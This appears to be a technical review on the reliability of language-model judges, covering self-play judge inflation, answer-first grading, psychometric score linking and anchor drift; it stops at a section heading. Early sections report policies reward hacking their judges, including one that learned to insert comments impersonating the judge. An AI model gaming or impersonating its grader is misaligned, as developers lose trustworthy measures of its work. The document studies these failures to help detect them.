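Zhou's largest gaps come from small models that were not allowed to reason at length. When Qwen3-4B could write out its reasoning on mathematics, it started at 83.6% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89.3%, the gap was slightly negative, so the judge was severe on balance. With so few wrong answers, the judge had little room to overstate accuracy. It was still lenient on mathematics, where it passed 54% of the wrong answers, and that leniency would matter much more if the policy later moved to harder problems.

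Models of other sizes gave similar results when Zhou suppressed their reasoning. Across four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the gap after training was between 0.53 and 0.64. Zhou suggests predicting the danger before training by multiplying the judge's initial false-acceptance rate by the share of wrong answers. This separates the high- and low-accuracy settings well, but it ranks the 8B model, which ended up with the second-largest gap, as the safest of the four. That model's judge accepted only 44% of wrong answers at first but 93% after self-play, so a judge may look strict before training only because it has not yet been given the answers that fool it.

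The effect also occurs without suppressed reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, policies wrote ordinary worked solutions to GSM8K problems. In one pairing of policy and judge, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy at any checkpoint. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The smaller policy's flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the judge, but the rise in false acceptance is still evidence against it.

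These policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used much larger models on competition-style mathematics. A policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its full hidden reasoning available, learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key instead reached 77%. The policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although its weights were frozen.

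*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar early gain and late collapse when a model evaluated its own answers, so not all judge-based training produces the flat accuracy seen in Zhou's runs. A judge's reward can produce real progress at first, but a developer without an answer key can't tell when it stops.

Newer judges can also be lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that do tasks on a computer. Most judges were lenient, though a smaller group, including GPT-5.2, was strict. Accepting an unfinished task as a success was the most common error for every judge and made up about two-thirds of all errors. A breakdown by type of error is more useful here than a single false-acceptance rate because it shows the developer what to test for.

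Zhou also produced the effect without changing any weights. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning enabled, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judged them all, and submitted one that it had passed. Unit tests determined whether the submitted programs worked. Going from one program per problem to the best of 16 raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. On a problem that the model can't solve, extra attempts only give it more chances to write a wrong program that it will pass.

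The wording of the grading prompt had an even larger effect for some judges. On the same 1,920 programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.106 under a strict prompt and +0.722 under a lenient one.

When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed inflation. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, accuracy did not change significantly, and false acceptance rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor false acceptance rose. The runs differed only in their random seed, so one run without inflation doesn't show that a training set-up is safe. The inflated runs also produced longer answers, whereas the answers that fooled the Qwen judge had become shorter, so tracking length would have given the wrong signal in one of the two model families.

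A judge's measured leniency depends on the answers it grades as well as on the judge itself. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as writers and judges of answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Like the judges of coding agents described earlier, these judges missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answer. They also recognised right answers less reliably on hard problems, so a policy that starts to solve harder problems may lower $T$ even if the judge is unchanged. Comparing checkpoints on problems of similar difficulty removes part of this effect.

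### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's ordinary grading prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stronger version also told it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but after self-play the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and the policy's answer passed only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but the share of wrong answers that passed fell to 1.2%.

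Both figures come from the 128-question subset, which has only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is about one mistake. The difference is still far too large to be chance. Zhou also had the judge solve all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers. The judge then passed 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, before and after self-play.

The explanation is that a plausible answer sways a judge that only has to assess it. Once the judge has committed to an answer, a wrong one can pass only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently, its false-acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

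$$F \leq 1 - \text{the judge's solving accuracy}.$$

The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems. If it had worked out its own answer before comparing, it should have passed at most about 7% of wrong answers. It passed 71.9% under the recompute prompt, which shows that it wasn't following that procedure. The prompt's output format may have contributed because it listed the score before the explanation, and the judge probably gave its verdict before writing any working.

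Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, show how the judge's ability enters. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $c$, there are $k$ possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If it passes only answers that match its own, then

$$T = c, \qquad F = \frac{1 - c}{k - 1}.$$

On four-option questions, a judge that solves 70% of them passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it solves only 25%, both rates are 25%, and its verdicts are no better than guessing. With free-form answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so $F$ is close to zero. But a weak judge then rejects most right answers, and it would still look excellent if we measured only false acceptance.

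Chen and colleagues also apply this formula to ordinary judges, assuming that a judge without an answer key must implicitly solve the problem. Zhou's results show that an ordinary judge can do much worse, so the formula is better read as an upper limit on what a judge of a given ability can achieve, which is how Chen and colleagues themselves treat it. On research mathematics questions with five options, their judge solved 26.7%, and its scores separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. On factual questions, it solved 56.7%, and its scores separated right from wrong answers much better.

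In Zhou's coding experiment, the effect of answering first also depended on the judge's ability. When an 8B judge solved the problem before grading, the best-of-16 gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

The experiment on school mathematics may overstate how well the remedy works. With its reasoning off, the policy got 20% of the problems right, while the same model solved 93% of them as a judge. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the policy would use its full ability, and the judge would also make many of its remaining mistakes. If the judge makes the same mistake as the policy on a share $r$ of the wrong answers, discrimination is $c - r$, which could be small even for a capable judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions resembling their own reasoning, and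 that checking by another model family tends to work better than self-checking. Using another family to solve the problems is therefore safer, provided it can solve them.

Zhou also used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy stayed flat. In three further runs with the Gemma policy, a separate Qwen3-4B solver kept false acceptance near 0.5%, though one of those three seeds had shown no inflation under the ordinary reward either. The solver also had reasoning enabled and could write 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so part of its advantage may come from longer reasoning.

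*Checking the Checkers* describes a related danger when the reference answer comes from the policy itself. In one training run, the reward went to answers that agreed with the majority of the policy's own attempts. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Having the judge answer first could fail in a similar way if training makes the judge and the policy converge on the same wrong answers, and detecting this would require a hidden answer key.

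None of these experiments tested open-ended work such as essays, which have no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge of such work might commit to a rubric or an executable test before reading it. The judge in the coding experiment could not just compare two numbers either. It sketched its own algorithm before scoring the program, and a gap of 0.227 remained. When it had to write a complete, runnable solution instead, the gap was 0.231.

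## Putting graded scores from two judge versions on one scale

Many judges return a grade, such as 7 out of 10, rather than pass or fail. A new version of such a judge may grade everything half a point higher, or it may crowd its grades into the middle of the scale. A developer who converts the grades to passes and fails loses most of the information about these changes. Exam boards face a similar problem whenever a test changes from one year to the next, and their methods need few changes to work for judges.

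### Two groups, two papers and some shared questions

Suppose an exam board replaces most of the questions on a paper, and the average mark rises from 30 out of 50 last year to 34 this year. This year's candidates may be more able, or the paper may be easier. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

Ten questions that appear in both papers can help distinguish an easier paper from a more able group. If both groups average 6.0 out of 10 on them, the groups look equally able, so the new paper must be easier. If this year's group averages 6.8 and last year's 6.0, the lead of 8 percentage points matches the lead on the whole paper, so this year's candidates are more able and the papers are about equally hard.

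Putting scores from two tests on one scale this way is called *linking*, or *equating* if the scores become interchangeable. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists this arrangement as "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". It relies on the strong assumption, stated in the *equate Package Vignette* (a guide to linking software), that the shared questions account for the whole difference in ability between the groups. If this year's candidates had seen the shared questions in advance, the board would mistake their preparation for ability.

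Boards often link estimates of difficulty rather than raw marks. Let $b_i$ be the difficulty of shared question $i$ as estimated from last year's data, and $b'_i$ its difficulty as estimated from this year's. Each year's estimates have their own arbitrary zero point. *Mean linking* moves this year's zero point to match last year's:

$$b^* = b' + B, \qquad B = \mu(b) - \mu(b'),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over the shared questions. *Mean/sigma linking* also matches the size of the units, using the standard deviation $\sigma$:

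$$b^* = A\,b' + B, \qquad A = \frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(b')}, \qquad B = \mu(b) - A\,\mu(b').$$

The same $A$ and $B$ convert the candidates' ability estimates. *On mean-sigma estimators and bias* shows that these estimates of $A$ and $B$ are slightly biased, by an amount that depends on the number of anchors and on how precisely the board knows their difficulty.

The average can also hide disagreement among the anchors. *Equating Constants with Mixed Item Types* (2004) considers 20 multiple-choice questions and one essay worth 4 points. Suppose the multiple-choice questions have shifted by 0.1 and the essay by 0.5. The equating constant is 0.17 if the essay counts as four questions, and 0.30 if it counts as much as all the multiple-choice questions together. The note advises plotting the two sets of difficulties against each other first, because questions that fall far from the line may no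 longer be the same questions in practice.

### Linking two judges

For judges, answers take the place of candidates, and judge versions take the place of examiners. Both versions grade the frozen anchors, which provide the overlap. The anchors are shared candidates rather than shared questions, but the arithmetic is the same. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also link through shared candidates in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They split large benchmarks into subsets and estimate the difficulty of each subset's questions separately. Every language model in their data answered every question, so they can use mean/sigma linking to put all the difficulties on one scale.

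Suppose the old judge gives the frozen anchors a mean of 5.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the new judge gives the same answers a mean of 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Mean linking subtracts 0.6 from every new score. Applying the mean/sigma formulas to the scores gives $A = 2.0/1.6 = 1.25$ and $B = 5.8 - 1.25 \times 6.4 = -2.2$.

| New judge's score | Old-scale score, mean linking | Old-scale score, mean/sigma linking |
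|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |

The methods give the same result at the anchors' average score and differ more the further a score is from it. If the policy's essays now mostly score 8, the choice of method changes its measured progress by 0.4 points. Mean/sigma linking fits this judge better because the judge's grades have bunched together, but it is more sensitive to noise. Random variation in a judge's grades increases their standard deviation, which the formula treats as wider use of the scale. Averaging several gradings of each anchor reduces the problem.

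*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how far scores shift with new versions of widely used models. Twelve models each graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They graded each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays stayed the same, so differences between versions came from the judges or the systems serving them.

| Change of judge | Change in mean score |
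|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Successive versions of Sonnet moved in opposite directions, so the last shift does not reliably predict the next. The twelve judges' mean scores were spread over 219 points, but their correlations with human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so the correlations would not have shown how much the judges differed. These are changes between commercial releases, and checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart may differ less.

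Linking removed most of the shift in averages. Without it, pupils' writing would have appeared to decline by 133 points when their school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 essays with human scores, the average spurious change was −0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6 across simulated deployments.

Linking was much less successful for individual essays. Across the judges, the typical error against the human score was 191 points before calibration. Subtracting a constant estimated from 10 essays reduced it to 167, and estimating the constant from 100 essays reduced it to 160. Linear linking, which also adjusts the spread, gave 154, which is too close to 160 to show that it works better. A more flexible method, which matches scores by their percentile, did worse at 178 because it overfitted the 100 essays. Most of the remaining error comes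 from judges and humans disagreeing about particular essays, which can't be fixed by applying the same adjustment to every essay.

### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

Means are enough when both judges grade every anchor once on one criterion. If some gradings are missing, or the judge scores several criteria that differ in strictness, the developer needs a model that separates these influences. The usual choice is the *many-facet Rasch model*. It works with odds, where a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and takes their natural logarithm. The unit is the *logit*. If $Y$ is the score that judge $j$ gives answer $n$ on item $i$, then

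$$\ln \frac{P(Y = k)}{P(Y = k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k).$$

The left side compares the chance of score $k$ with the chance of the score just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the item (a task or a grading criterion), $\alpha_j$ the judge's severity, and $\tau_k$ the threshold for score $k$. Better answers raise the odds of the higher score, while harder items, stricter judges and higher thresholds lower them.

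Take a pass/fail decision on a borderline answer, for which the right side is zero and the chance of passing is 0.50. If the judge's severity falls by 0.4 logits, the chance becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{1 + e^{0.4}} = 0.60.$$

The same shift raises the pass rate of an answer that used to pass 90% of the time to only 93%, so it is much harder to see in such answers. On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the shift raises a middling answer's expected score from 1.50 to 1.81.

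In this equation too, higher scores can come from better answers or a more lenient judge. Adding 0.4 to both the quality of every answer and the judge's severity leaves every probability unchanged. If the old judge grades only old answers and the new judge only new ones, a rise of 0.4 logits could therefore have either cause.

Frozen anchors remove the ambiguity because their quality, $\theta$, is the same for both judges. If the anchors' log-odds rise by 0.1, severity must have fallen by 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 of the rise comes from the new answers being better. If the anchors' quality is also known on the reference standard's scale, the developer can fix $\theta$ at those values and estimate each judge's leniency as well as the change in leniency between them.

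Frozen anchors cannot be used to detect exploitation, so the remaining 0.3 may not reflect better work. The developer therefore uses the key to fix the quality of fresh anchors and re-estimates the judge's severity on these answers alone. If the judge is 0.1 logits more lenient than before on frozen anchors but 0.7 logits more lenient on fresh ones, it overrates the current policy's answers in particular.

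An answer key usually shows only whether an answer is right, so it does not supply values of $\theta$ directly. One solution is to have careful graders score the anchors once, fit the model to their scores and keep the resulting values of $\theta$. Another is to leave $\theta$ out and compare the judges' scores separately for right and wrong answers.

### A scale set by human graders

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the first solution to social media comments rather than model answers. They started from a collection in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. From these ratings they estimated how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was. They then had nine language models rate 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings.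 They kept the comments' and questions' values fixed and estimated only the judges' severities and the thresholds.

Higher severity here means a judge needs more evidence before it calls a comment hateful. All nine models had lower severities than the median human, so they flagged comments as hateful more readily. The estimates ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This 1.09-logit gap means that, for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories were about three times GPT-5.4's.

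Changing the prompt also changed the judges' severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. GPT-OSS 120B's severity changed by about 0.6 logits, more than the shift in the worked example above. When they asked the questions one at a time, MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at −0.49. A developer who edits the grading prompt should therefore link the scores again, even if the model is the same.

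A single severity per judge was also too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of a model and a question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severities would predict, but they were generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. Testing specialists would call this a form of differential item functioning. An average over all ten questions would hide these differences, just as an average over anchors could hide that a judge has become more lenient on depth and stricter on grammar.

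The study also shows the risk of linking two scales through a single question. To compare the human scale with one estimated from the language models alone, Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the two on the sentiment question. The two scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But if language models interpret the sentiment question differently from people, that difference would shift every other question on the linked scale. Using more anchor questions would reduce the effect of a difference in any one of them.

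### Judges that become less discerning

A Rasch model gives every judge the same sharpness. A real judge may instead lose some of its ability to tell good work from bad, as the image judge in Chen and Pan's experiment did. The *graded response model* allows for this:

$$P(Y \geq k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \beta_k)}}.$$

This is the probability that an answer of quality $\theta$ receives at least score $k$. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which that probability is one half, and the slope $a$ determines how quickly the probability rises around it. A more lenient judge has lower thresholds, and a less discerning judge has a flatter slope.

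Suppose a judge's pass threshold is 0, right answers have quality 1, and wrong answers have quality −1. With a slope of 2, the judge passes 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. If the slope drops to 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, it passes 62% and 38%. If two-thirds of the anchor answers are wrong, the overall pass rate rises from 37% to 46%, and the judge seems to have become more lenient. If two-thirds are right, the rate falls from 63% to 54%, and the same judge seems stricter. The developer can avoid mistaking a change in slope for a change in threshold by reporting right and wrong answers separately or by estimating the slope.

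Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to seven judges of summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. Each judge graded the same work under four wordings of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. In the fitted model, each wording is a test question with its own slope and thresholds, and the quality of each piece of work is the same under all four wordings.

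They set two minimum standards. First, the coefficient of variation of the grades' precision across wordings should be at most 0.10. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On the fluency of summaries, the coefficient was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

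Changing the prompt reduced both weaknesses. When GPT-4o judged how natural a conversation sounded, more detailed instructions cut the variation between wordings from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason step by step cut the variation to 0.01. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised the reliable share of the variance from 57% to 95%. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. A five-point scale with a detailed rubric therefore looks like a better starting point for linking judges than a three-point scale with brief instructions.

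Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with people. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimates of quality rose with the human scores, though at different rates, which rescaling can correct. For the visual quality of edited images, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. Those judges seem to have been measuring something else, and no choice of $A$ and $B$ would make their scores comparable with human ones.

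However, this study's method is poorly suited to detecting drift because it fits a separate model to each judge and centres quality near zero each time. If a judge became uniformly more lenient, its thresholds would fall but its quality estimates would hardly change, so comparing those estimates would not reveal the shift. The developer should instead fit one model to both judge versions, with a single $\theta$ for each shared anchor.

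Removing severity does not make judges agree either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the many-facet model separately to grades from eight human raters and from 17 small open models on the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With just the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69, so weak judges and non-expert raters explain part of the disagreement.

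Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary lay from the scores predicted from quality, severity and criterion. The cases that people rated erratically were mostly not the ones that language models rated erratically. Language models had particular trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of the cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A developer will get a noisier estimate of a judge's severity by using only the criterion it handles worst than by using several criteria.

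### The rescoring trap

So far, both judge versions have graded the same anchors afresh. Having only the new judge regrade stored essays, then comparing its scores with those the essays received earlier in training, saves work but can mislead. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain why in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. They work at ETS, an American testing organisation where examiners rescore old papers to check that marking standards have held.

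The trouble comes from choosing papers by their original scores. Imagine a judge that passes half of all essays and is somewhat noisy. When it grades an essay again, it passes 80% of those it passed the first time and 20% of those it failed. The judge never changes. A developer now picks 90 essays that passed and 10 that failed, and has the judge grade them again:

| | Passes again | Fails again | Total |
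|---|---|---|---|
| Originally passed | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Originally failed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The number of passes falls from 90 to 74, so the judge looks 16 percentage points stricter. If the developer had picked 20 passes and 80 failures, the judge would have passed 16 from each group, or 32 in all, and would have looked 12 points more lenient. With 50 of each, it would have passed 50 and looked unchanged. An essay that passed was more likely than average to have been graded generously by chance, and that advantage does not carry over when the judge grades it again.

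Donoghue and Sgammato illustrate the same point with a scorer whose second score is a coin toss between 1 and 2. Depending on the selection, that scorer looks steady, 0.4 points stricter or 0.3 points more lenient. (Their printed table seems to have its row and column labels swapped. According to its caption, the row probabilities are identical in all three cases, which fits the idea of an unchanged scorer only if the rows are the original scores.)

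Self-rewarding training can easily lead to a bad choice of answers to regrade, because schemes like that of Yuan and colleagues keep only the best- and worst-scoring answers. If the new judge regrades the stored best-scoring answers, it will tend to score them lower even if its standards are the same.

The remedy is to compare the new judge's grades with a second set of the old judge's grades from the original period, separately for each original score level. The second set shows how much scores change by chance. In the example, the old judge's second grading passes 80% of the essays it originally passed and 20% of those it originally failed. Suppose a new judge passes 90% and 30%, making it 10 percentage points more lenient at both levels. On the selection of 90 original passes and 10 original failures, it passes 81 + 3 = 84 essays, so comparing that total with the original 90 makes it look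 stricter.

To combine the levels, let $d_k$ be the new judge's mean score minus the mean of the old judge's second gradings, for essays that originally scored $k$. Let $s_k$ be the standard error of that difference and $w_k$ the share of all original essays that scored $k$. The test statistic that performed best in Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations is

$$z = \frac{\sum_k w_k d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}.$$

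If the judge has not changed, $z$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 suggest drift. In the simulations, this test raised a false alarm about 2% of the time, however the papers were selected. The ordinary paired comparison's false-alarm rate was reasonable when the selection mirrored the original score distribution, but far too high when the selection took equal numbers of papers from each score level. Testing programmes sometimes depart from the original distribution because a proportional sample may contain too few papers at a rare score to show what went wrong at that score.

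Unlike a human examiner, a language model run without randomness may repeat its first score exactly, in which case a second grading cannot show how much chance affected the first. A new version with the same average severity but different quirks would still give lower scores to the answers the old version rated highest and higher scores to those it rated lowest. Selecting and grouping anchors by an answer key avoids this problem, because the key does not depend on the old judge's mistakes.

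Essays have no answer key, but someone else's grade can serve as one. In the ENEM data, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this pattern must be the same selection effect, because errors in the human scores helped decide which essays counted as weakest and strongest, but the judges may also be bunching their grades. For a fairer test, Sunkavalli used four sets of English school essays, each marked by two trained people, with one person's marks used to group the essays and the other's to measure the judges' severity. All eleven judges were still relatively stricter on better essays in two of the sets, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. Whether a constant correction is enough therefore depends on the task, and a developer should check it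 on anchors that span the range of quality.

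## Finding reference items that have themselves changed

Linking two judges works only if the anchors have kept their difficulty, and an item's difficulty can change while its wording stays the same. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a medical exam question about HIV. In 1986 it tested an obscure point of immunology, but by 1992 it was about current events. An exam board that still counted it as hard would have overrated the 1992 candidates.

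Testing specialists call this *item parameter drift*, a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination between occasions. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) is the corresponding difference between groups, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on an item. For judges, the groups can be two versions of the judge.

Here, an anchor's difficulty measures how rarely the judge passes it. If the judge passes a stored answer in 27% of repeated gradings, the log-odds of a pass are −1.0, so the difficulty is 1.0. With 100 gradings, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 0.2 logits.

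### Testing for DIF and drift

Suppose a judge marks answers on ten pass/fail criteria, including depth, and a new version of the judge seems more generous about depth. It may just be more generous about everything, so the *Mantel–Haenszel* method compares only answers with the same total score.

| Total score | Old judge passes on depth | New judge passes on depth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 10 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
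| 7 out of 10 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

At each total $j$, let $A_j$ and $B_j$ be the numbers of answers that the new judge passes and fails on depth, $C_j$ and $D_j$ the same numbers for the old judge, and $T_j$ the sum of all four. The combined odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_j A_j D_j / T_j}{\sum_j B_j C_j / T_j} = \frac{16 + 16}{6 + 6} = 2.67.$$

Among answers with the same total, the odds of passing on depth are 2.67 times as high with the new judge. ETS converts this odds ratio, $\alpha$, to $\Delta = -2.35 \ln \alpha$. It classifies an absolute value of $\Delta$ up to 1 as negligible, and 1.5 or more as large if the value is also significantly greater than 1 (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022, *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*). Here the absolute value is 2.3, which is large.

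Logistic regression can also show whether the difference depends on the total. With $s$ for the total score and $g$ equal to 0 for the old judge and 1 for the new one, the developer fits

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 s g.$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ is the new judge's extra generosity about depth at every total. A nonzero $\beta_3$ means that this generosity varies with the total. For example, the new judge may be generous only to weak answers, a pattern that a single odds ratio can hide by averaging across totals.

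To detect drift over time, exam boards usually compare difficulties directly. An anchor's *displacement* is roughly the gap between its difficulty on file and the one estimated from the new data. *How to Treat Omitted Responses in Rasch Model-Based Equating* (Shin, 2009) gives typical cut-offs of 0.3 to 0.5 logits. O'Neill's team describes two American medical boards that use 0.6 and typically flag 5% to 30% of their anchors, depending on the exam.

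The *robust z* compares an anchor's change with the changes in all the others:

$$z_i = \frac{D_i - \text{Md}}{0.74 \times \text{IQR}},$$

where $D_i$ is the change in difficulty, Md the median change and IQR the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the changes. Boards usually flag values beyond ±1.96. A few extreme items hardly affect the median or the IQR, whereas they can distort a mean and standard deviation.

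A flag alone is weak evidence that an item has changed. *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (He, 2022) re-estimated the difficulty of about 9,700 questions from an American school test after at least four years and flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of them, depending on the subject. But the flagging formula compares each change with the spread of all the changes, so if the changes follow a normal distribution, it flags about 5% of items however small the changes are. A developer should therefore also require a minimum change, such as 0.3 logits.

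Shin compared the two statistics in simulations where 5 of 20 anchors had drifted by 1.2 logits. Displacement found all five but also flagged stable anchors. The robust z never flagged a stable anchor, but it missed some of the drifted ones in small samples. In one set of simulations, some candidates skipped questions. When Shin left those responses blank, the robust z found an average of 3.3 drifted anchors with 200 candidates and all five with 3,000. When Shin counted them as wrong, the robust z found only about half, even with 3,000 candidates. By analogy, a developer should record an unreadable verdict from a judge as missing rather than as a fail.

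### An example with five anchors

Suppose two versions of a judge each grade the same five stored answers many times.

| Anchor | Earlier difficulty | Later difficulty | Change | Change relative to all five | Change relative to the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.35 | −0.35 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.23 | +0.05 |
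| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.20 | −0.72 | −0.90 |

The mean change is −0.48, so the judge seems to have become 0.48 logits more lenient. Without the fifth anchor, which moved by −1.20, the estimate falls to 0.30 logits. An answer that used to pass half the time would now pass 62% of the time by the first estimate and 57% by the second.

*Purification* is the procedure for setting such anchors aside. In the first round, the developer assumes that all five are stable and flags any anchor whose change differs from the mean change by more than 0.5 logits. Only the fifth is flagged, at −0.72. In the second round, the developer links the scales again using the other four. None of them differs from the new mean by more than 0.05 logits, so the procedure stops.

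The first round also makes the four good anchors look harder than before, by up to 0.23 logits, because the fifth has pulled the average down. With a cut-off of 0.2, the developer would have discarded the third anchor as well, an error known as *swamping*. As a precaution, *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* removes only the item with the largest change before testing the rest again. Mantel–Haenszel tests need purification too, because a criterion with DIF distorts the totals used for matching.

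An ordinary z-score would have missed the fifth anchor, whose robust z is about −24. Among five values, none can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. With so few anchors, however, the robust z can make a small deviation look large. If the third anchor had moved by −0.20 instead of −0.25, its robust z would have been 2.7 for a deviation of 0.1 logits.

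### The circularity, and what a key adds

The example assumes that the four anchors that moved together are stable. The data would fit equally well if the judge had become 1.20 logits more lenient, the fifth anchor had stayed the same, and the other four had each become about 0.9 logits harder. An anchor drifts only relative to other anchors that the developer assumes are stable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state the problem formally. If items discriminate equally well, any constant can be added to the difference between the groups and subtracted from every item's own shift without changing the probability of any response. They choose the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute item shifts. In the example, this sum is 1.00 logits if the general change is −0.30 and 3.60 if it is −1.20. For equally discriminating items,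 this rule takes the median change as the general change, and it identifies the right explanation if more than half of the items are stable.

That condition would fail if, for example, three of the five anchors had leaked into the training data and moved by −1.20 while the other two moved by −0.30. The median would then be −1.20, and the developer would discard the two good anchors. Items from one source are likely to leak together, so it is safer to draw anchors from several sources and to include some written after the training data was collected.

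An answer key removes part of the circularity, because the developer knows which answers are right and can count the wrong ones a judge passes without assuming anything about the other anchors. The key can also help explain an outlier. A more lenient judge passes more right answers and more wrong ones, whereas a judge that has memorised a task's correct answer should pass more right answers but fewer wrong ones. Memorisation could therefore explain the fifth anchor's change if that anchor is a right answer, but not if it is a wrong one.

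But answers can become harder to judge even when the key stays the same. A judge will miss a false assumption deep in a long proof more often than a slip in a three-line sum. That may be why the fixed judges described earlier passed more of the failed patches from stronger coding agents.

### How verifiable anchors go bad

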